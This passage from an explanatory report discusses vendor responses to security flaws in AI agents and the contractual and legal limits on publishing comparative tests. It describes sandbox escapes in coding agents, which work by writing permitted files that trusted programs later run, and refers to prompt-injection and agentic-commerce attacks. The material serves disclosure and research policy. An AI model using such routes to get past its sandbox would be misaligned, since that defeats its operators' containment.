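A5, A6 and A7 appear to have no flaws only because they are missing from the table. Lee and colleagues left out every report that a vendor had dismissed as intended behaviour, so an agent could be missing because it had no flaws or because its vendor rejected all the reports about it. The vendors mainly argued that the attacks begin with something the user does. The researchers replied that these actions are as ordinary as searching the web or copying a software project.

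"Duplicate" means that someone else had already reported the flaw. The table contains three duplicates, though the text counts two. These cases show that an embargo can't keep a flaw secret from people who find it independently. According to a footnote, the vendor of A2 had patched one of its duplicates, but a reader counting repairs in the table would miss this because the flaw is labeled only as a duplicate.

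### Three platforms and one deadline

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) named the platforms before the embargo ended. It covers three platforms that let AI agents find and pay for services: Coralos, Fetch.AI's uAgents and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Louck reports 33 vulnerabilities, one of which combines three others, and calls them protocol-level, though many lie in one platform's own code.

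Louck notified all three on 6 July 2026 and set a 90-day embargo ending on 4 October. The notices went to a general email address at Coralos, a security address at Fetch.AI and Google's bounty programme for open-source software. The paper is dated 27 July, three weeks after the notices. It withholds the exact places in the code and the working attacks, which Louck scheduled for release on 4 October. It still discloses more than FIRST's middle course, because it gives the type of each flaw and explains how some of the attacks work. Louck had also released the benchmark data and a defensive program that operators could install without waiting for a platform to change.

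By the time of the paper, Google's programme had declined the AP2 reports because of their tier. That decision was about the programme's scope and doesn't show that the flaws were harmless. Coralos and Fetch.AI hadn't yet answered, but three weeks is a short time to judge them by, and Coralos had fixed a vulnerability that Louck and two colleagues identified in an earlier study.

The number of findings is also a poor basis for comparing vendors. AP2 has 14, Coralos 11 and Fetch.AI 8, but these are different kinds of product: AP2 is a payment protocol with sample software, Coralos is a server, and Fetch.AI's uAgents is a framework for building agents. The counts also combine attacks that Louck demonstrated on running systems with others established by analysing the code. For Coralos users, it is more useful to know that ten of the 11 findings were still present in the platform's next version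 than to know the total.

### Similar flaws, different answers

In July 2026 the security company Pillar published seven findings about four coding agents. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes ways around the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep an agent from affecting the rest of the computer. In most cases the agent didn't have to break out, because it wrote a file it was allowed to write and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on that file.

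| Product | Findings | Responses that Pillar lists |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 4, one of them shared | All fixed |
| OpenAI's Codex | 2, one of them shared | Both fixed, one with a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
| Google's Gemini CLI | 1, shared | Fixed |
| Google's Antigravity | 2 | Both accepted as valid, with a lower severity |

The shared finding affected Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. Pillar marks it as fixed and links to one advisory, but gives no separate dates or versions for the three products.

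The closest comparison is between a Cursor flaw and an Antigravity flaw that Pillar puts in the same group. In both, the agent could change a project's settings file, and the product later ran what the file contained. Cursor fixed its flaw in version 3.0.0, and the flaw received a CVE identifier. Google praised the report's "exceptional quality" but lowered the severity because the attack was hard to carry out. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, citing the news site Neowin, reports that Google didn't patch either Antigravity flaw.

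Google argues that an attacker must first trick a developer into trusting a malicious project. Pillar counters that developers run this risk every day. Both can be right, since a vendor may use severity to decide what to fix first, while a customer wants to know whether the attack is possible at all. Pillar also stands to gain from the wider view, because it sells a product that watches for this kind of handover between an agent and other programs.

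### How a record of repairs becomes a ranking

Pillar did not rank the four products, but readers could rank Cursor last by counting findings or first by counting repairs. Neither ranking means much, because Pillar's researchers chose which products to examine and how long to spend on each.

Companies that invite reports tend to have more flaws on record. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research in which bug bounties increased the number of reports. If D's vendor pays a bounty and accepts most reports, while E's vendor pays nothing and often calls a flaw intended behaviour, D would probably have more flaws on record.

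| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that exist, which nobody knows | 40 | 80 |
| Flaws that outsiders report | 20 | 10 |
| Reports accepted and given a CVE identifier | 18 | 4 |
| Flaws repaired | 15 | 4 |
| Repairs as a share of accepted reports | 83% | 100% |
| Repairs as a share of all reports | 75% | 40% |

E has twice as many flaws as D but fewer than a quarter as many CVE identifiers, and its vendor can truthfully advertise that it repairs every flaw it accepts. Only the last row shows that the vendor rejected most of the reports researchers sent. A table that omits rejected reports, like the one in *Takedown*, can't include that row.

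Response times are hard to compare. CERT/CC counts from the first attempt to contact the vendor, but a vendor might count from when the report reached the right department or when it reproduced the attack. In the jailbreak note, X had 17 days to respond before publication and Google had 50. If A's vendor finishes its repair on day 20 but an embargo makes it wait for the others until day 90, a table of release dates will make it look as slow as the last vendor to finish. A quick repair may also be incomplete, as Brave said of Perplexity's first attempt to fix Comet.

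### The case for publishing responses

CERT/CC holds that the public deserves to know how vendors handle flaws, as well as what the flaws are. This argument is especially strong for prompt injection, which no vendor can fully prevent. A buyer who expects every assistant to have more flaws may care more about how its vendor handles the next report than about whether 12 or 15 of 100 attacks succeeded this time.

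A vendor's answer is also easier to verify than its product's overall security. The statement that E's vendor received a report on 1 March and hadn't replied by 15 April doesn't depend on sampling, a judge or a choice of weights. As with an entry in the AI Agent Index, the vendor can improve its record without a new test. If researchers never report that a vendor refused or didn't reply, a company that ignores them faces no consequences, and its customers don't learn that they need to protect themselves. Published responses also show researchers in advance which vendors may need a coordinator.

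A fair comparison would require the same flaw, equally good evidence and notice on the same day. The studies above only partly meet these conditions. Louck notified everyone at once, but about different flaws, and Pillar doesn't give the dates of its reports. CERT/CC comes closest, because it notified five AI companies of the same jailbreaks on 6 March. When its note appeared 50 days later, one of the five had supplied a statement. Publishing this about named companies is reasonable, as long as nobody presents it as showing whose service was safest or who had repaired the flaw.

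For the invented study, a useful table would give the date and channel of each notice, the vendor's answer in its own words, and the result of retesting any fix. It would include rejected reports and distinguish vendors that refused from those that never replied. The team could leave out CVE counts or print them beside the number of reports each vendor received. If a vendor hasn't fixed the flaw and publication would endanger customers, the team can withhold that vendor's row and set a date for adding it. The team can also add vendors' statements to an online table after publication, as CERT/CC does with its notes.

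## What do contracts and the law let a tester publish?

The team in the invented study has to accept five sets of terms before it can test assistants A to E. Any set could restrict the attacks, the comparison or the publication. If the team goes ahead anyway, E's vendor could close the team's account, sue for breach of contract, or sue over the statement that E did worst.

### DeWitt clauses

A DeWitt clause is a licence term that forbids customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's consent. It is named after David DeWitt, a database researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In 1982 DeWitt and two colleagues, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill, wrote a speed test for databases, ran it on several products and published the results, which showed that Oracle's database was very slow. According to eWeek, which interviewed DeWitt, Oracle's Larry Ellison telephoned the head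 of DeWitt's department. Oracle then added the clause to its licence.

Other vendors copied Oracle's clause. Brent Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause* quotes an older licence for Microsoft's SQL Server that required Microsoft's written approval before a customer disclosed any benchmark result. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) describes such clauses as a primary reason database benchmarks often compare anonymous systems. If so, researchers in that field often withhold product names because of the vendors' contracts rather than doubts about their own measurements.

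A vendor with a veto can block accurate results, as well as tests it argues would mislead buyers because they used an old version or a badly configured product. If vendors A to D consented to publication and E refused, readers would see the same incomplete picture as after a silent withdrawal of the kind METR's terms allowed.

Databricks dropped its own DeWitt clause in November 2021, after publishing a standard test in which its product did very well and its competitor Snowflake's did not. According to the database blog Small Datum (2021), the new terms let anyone publish results for Databricks' product, provided Databricks may publish results for theirs. Snowflake responded with its own figures and told readers how to repeat the test for about $300. Dicken writes in *Transparency in benchmarking*, a post on the database company PlanetScale's blog, that many cloud vendors still restrict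 comparisons.

### What AI and cloud providers' terms restrict

Four kinds of clause affect comparative tests, and each discourages different forms of report.

| Clause | Example | What it mainly discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing benchmarks | The older SQL Server licence | Named tables and rankings |
| Ban on bypassing safeguards | OpenAI's terms | Any report that requires an attack on the product, even with the name masked |
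| Ban on building competitors | Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms | Comparisons by companies that sell rival products |
| Reciprocal clause | Amazon's cloud terms | Comparisons by rivals, and reports that leave out details |

AWS's *Service Terms* (2026), which cover Amazon's cloud services and its AI coding tool Kiro, include a reciprocal clause on testing. Customers may test the services and publish comparisons, but they must give AWS and their readers everything needed to repeat the test. AWS may then test the publisher's own products and publish the results, whatever those products' terms say. Small Datum (2020) raises the possibility that this would let Amazon respond to a competitor that uses a DeWitt clause to prohibit publishing benchmarks of its product.

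A university has no product for AWS to test, so the requirement to disclose full test details matters more to it. That requirement suits speed tests better than security tests, where testers may withhold working attacks, as Gray Swan's organisers did with most of theirs. Read literally, the AWS clause wouldn't let a team publish its success rate while keeping the planted text secret. It wouldn't let a team mask product names either, because nobody can repeat a test on a product identified only as "System 3". For products still in beta, AWS treats a customer's test observations as confidential, so they can't appear in a public report.

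Anthropic's terms vary by type of access. Its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to anyone using an API key (a code that lets a program call the model), forbid customers to build a competing product or reverse engineer the service. The listed use restrictions don't mention publishing test results, and customers own the model's responses, which makes it easier to publish transcripts. A security company that only compares Claude with its own product isn't obviously building a competitor, but it comes closer if it uses Claude's answers to improve that product.

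Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover the Claude app, are stricter. They generally forbid automated access without an API key, so a script that made 100 attempts through the app would probably break them. They also forbid bypassing "protective measures", as well as conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". That last clause could be stretched to cover an unflattering ranking, although it doesn't mention reviews or benchmarks.

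In June 2025, OpenAI's *Services Agreement* prohibited customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations" and, with some exceptions, from using the model's output to develop competing models. OpenAI's *Business Terms* also ban attacks that try to extract the model itself.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of their platforms, which often included getting past the model's guardrails. The terms varied widely in detail, and the paper found that researchers often had to guess whether borderline work was allowed.

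For tests of AI products, bans on bypassing safeguards may be a bigger obstacle than DeWitt clauses. Leaving the vendor's name out of the report doesn't help, because the attack itself would be the breach. A protocol-level finding avoids the problem if the team can establish it by reading a public specification, without an account on anyone's product.

### The Network Associates case

The best-known US ruling on a ban of this kind concerned security software. Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus products and a firewall called Gauntlet, printed a notice on its disks and download page forbidding customers to disclose benchmark results or publish reviews without its consent. In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion published a review of six firewalls, including Gauntlet, even though Network Associates had apparently refused its request for permission. Gauntlet did poorly,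 and Network Associates protested, quoting the notice.

New York's attorney general investigated Network Associates and took it to court. The company replied that it had never enforced the ban, that it was replacing the wording, and that other software companies had similar terms. In the replacement notice, it only asked testers to check with the company that they had the current version.

In January 2003 a New York trial court ruled against the company on a narrow ground. FindLaw's *People v. Network Associates* reproduces the opinion. The notice listed the bans under "rules and regulations" and told customers to read the licence, but the licence didn't contain the bans and stated that it was the entire agreement. A customer could therefore conclude that some law or outside authority prohibited reviews. The state had to show only that the wording could mislead, not that it had misled anyone.

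The court barred Network Associates from using the notice and ordered it to warn the attorney general 30 days before restricting reviews or test results again. It postponed its decision on any fine until the company had counted the copies sold with the notice. Neowin's *Court Rules Against Network Associates* reported that the company vowed to appeal.

The ruling didn't make DeWitt clauses illegal, and a vendor can avoid both faults the court found by putting a clearly worded ban in the licence itself. Congress went further in 2016 with the Consumer Review Fairness Act, which voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from reviewing a product or assessing its performance. Because the Act protects individuals, it may not help a university or company that accepts the terms.

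### Could AI companies enforce their terms?

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that US courts would enforce many AI terms of use. A licence is strongest when the company owns what it licenses. US copyright law requires a human author, so Henderson and Lemley argue that AI companies probably own neither their models' output nor the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

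The companies can still rely on contract law. US courts usually hold users to terms they have clicked to accept, but not to terms only posted on a website. Even a valid contract can be unenforceable if it creates a right similar to copyright that copyright law doesn't grant. Federal appeals courts disagree about when this happens. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to be the hardest to enforce and narrow rules against harmful use to have a better chance.

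Henderson and Lemley also doubt that the main US anti-hacking law helps the companies much. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people who are allowed to use a computer system don't break that law merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose. Henderson and Lemley conclude that talking a model into an answer its developer wanted to block isn't hacking under the law, although some other scholars think a hacking claim might succeed.

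Their argument only partly covers benchmarks, because it concerns copying outputs and weights, whereas "40 of 100 attempts succeeded" is a fact the team measured. Whether copyright law would override a promise to keep such a fact secret is a separate question. But the terms bind only those who agreed to them, so a journalist who gets the results from the team has made no promise to E's vendor.

A vendor can also close the team's account without going to court, and so prevent the team from retesting the next version. Anthropic's commercial terms let it end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice.

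### Suits over a negative comparison

A vendor can sue over what a review claims even if the reviewer never accepted any terms. In 1970 *Consumer Reports*, the magazine of the non-profit Consumers Union, wrote that the sound of instruments from a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued, and the trial judge awarded it about $115,000 after finding that the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers and that the engineer responsible must have known this.

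An appeals court overturned the award, and the US Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1984 in *Bose v. Consumers Union*. Bose had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the magazine knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. A poor choice of words to describe an ambiguous experience didn't meet that standard. The lower courts had treated Bose as a public figure, and the Supreme Court left open whether the same standard applies to every claim that a publisher has disparaged a product.

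Under that standard, accidentally swapping the figures for A and E would probably not make the team liable, but publishing E's figure of 40 after discovering that the software had miscounted could. The statement "E is the least secure assistant" is less useful scientifically than the figure of 40, but not necessarily riskier under US law. If the team states the facts behind it, a court may treat it as an opinion that nobody can prove false. A dispute over a few words can still take years in court, as it did for Consumers Union.

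In February 2017 CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop the testing firm NSS Labs from publishing a comparison of security products. CrowdStrike had declined to take part in the public test, and NSS had obtained its product through a reseller. CrowdStrike argued that this broke its contract terms and that the results were incomplete. The court refused the request, and NSS released the results the next day, with a poor rating for CrowdStrike.

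NSS and CrowdStrike settled the lawsuit in 2019. NSS then withdrew its assessment and acknowledged that the results were inaccurate because the testers hadn't properly turned on the product's preventive features. Buyers had been able to read the inaccurate rating for two years, which is the strongest practical argument for letting vendors check a test's configuration. Because the case settled, no court decided whether CrowdStrike's terms could lawfully forbid the test.

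In 2018, NSS sued CrowdStrike, other vendors and the standards body AMTSO, accusing them of conspiring to restrict independent tests. The suit ended without a ruling against the vendors. NSS closed in 2020, citing the pandemic.

### Where the law differs outside the United States

A ranking published online can lead to a defamation claim in another country. In England, someone who is sued and defends a statement as true has to prove that it is, whereas in the United States a company that sues usually has to prove the statement false. However, England's Defamation Act 2013 requires a company to show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious financial loss. The Act also protects peer-reviewed statements in scientific journals unless the author acted with malice, but this protection doesn't cover a paper posted online before peer review.

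German courts give product testers wide freedom as long as they test neutrally and competently and genuinely try to be objective. This favours independent laboratories over vendors. EU law requires vendors that use comparisons in their advertising to compare relevant features objectively and in a way that others can verify. Snyk's decision to publish its data would help make its comparison verifiable.

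The EU's Software Directive lets lawful users of a program observe, study and test how it works to figure out the ideas behind it, and a contract can't take that right away. The right doesn't expressly include publishing a comparison, and it fits software on the user's own computer better than a model the vendor hosts.

The terms often determine which country's law applies. Anthropic's commercial terms choose Irish law and arbitration in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and California law for everyone else. xAI's terms send disputes to Texas and DeepSeek's send them to Hangzhou, as Davidson and colleagues note. Our invented team could face five separate disputes over one table.

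### Protection for good-faith research

Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, but companies can still sue. Researchers, with some support from the Justice Department, asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the rules against breaking digital locks. In 2024 the office found that no exemption was needed because, in its view, getting around a model's guardrails doesn't break those rules.

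In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other researchers proposed that AI companies make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, a commitment not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. The second is to protect researchers' accounts, for instance by letting independent reviewers approve researchers in advance or hear appeals after a suspension. This matters because a company can close an account much more easily than it can sue.

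At that time OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already offered some legal protection for security research, but Anthropic and Meta kept the right to decide who was acting in good faith. The protection may also be too narrow. Piao and colleagues found that many vendors' policies don't mention AI flaws and that some exclude jailbreaks. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard promise of legal protection for AI research. Each company chooses whether to adopt it, so the team would have to check all five vendors for it.

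Legislators could instead act on the terms themselves. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. A penalty would address clauses that customers obey even though companies never take them to court.

### Testers restrict publicity too

MLCommons, which masked the results of its jailbreak benchmark, restricts how companies may use its benchmarks' names and unofficial results in publicity. A company that advertises a result from the MLPerf speed tests that MLCommons hasn't verified must disclose that it is unverified. Without such a rule, a vendor could repeatedly run a practice version of a safety test on its own model and advertise the best score under MLCommons' name.

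A tester's labelling rule resembles a DeWitt clause, since both let the owner of something valuable set conditions on what others may publish about it. But a DeWitt clause can suppress a bad result completely, whereas a labelling rule lets the result appear with a warning. The labelling rule would become harder to defend if it also stopped independent researchers from reporting that a benchmark gives unreliable results.

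MITRE, by contrast, let vendors use its data to make claims of 100%. Publicity rules might have prevented some of those claims, but such rules bind only the companies that accept them.

### How many studies do these rules prevent?

Henderson and Lemley warn that AI terms may deter honest researchers while doing little to stop criminals. They say, without giving a source, that AI companies have threatened researchers over results the companies disliked. They also report that, as of 2025, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its model's terms, though some had suspended accounts. For example, the image-generation company Midjourney closed the accounts of Reid Southen, an illustrator who had shown that its system could reproduce images from films.

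The vendor Databricks said that DeWitt clauses in database licenses lead researchers to mask their results. This is plausible, but Databricks was promoting its own change of policy at the time. In the Network Associates case, the ban did not stop the one review known to have challenged it.

Many of the AI studies described above named the products they attacked, so the terms don't stop everyone. But published studies don't show how many others university lawyers rejected, or how many researchers dropped a company from a comparison after reading its terms. Ethics boards and legal departments may have records of such cases, but nobody appears to have collected them.
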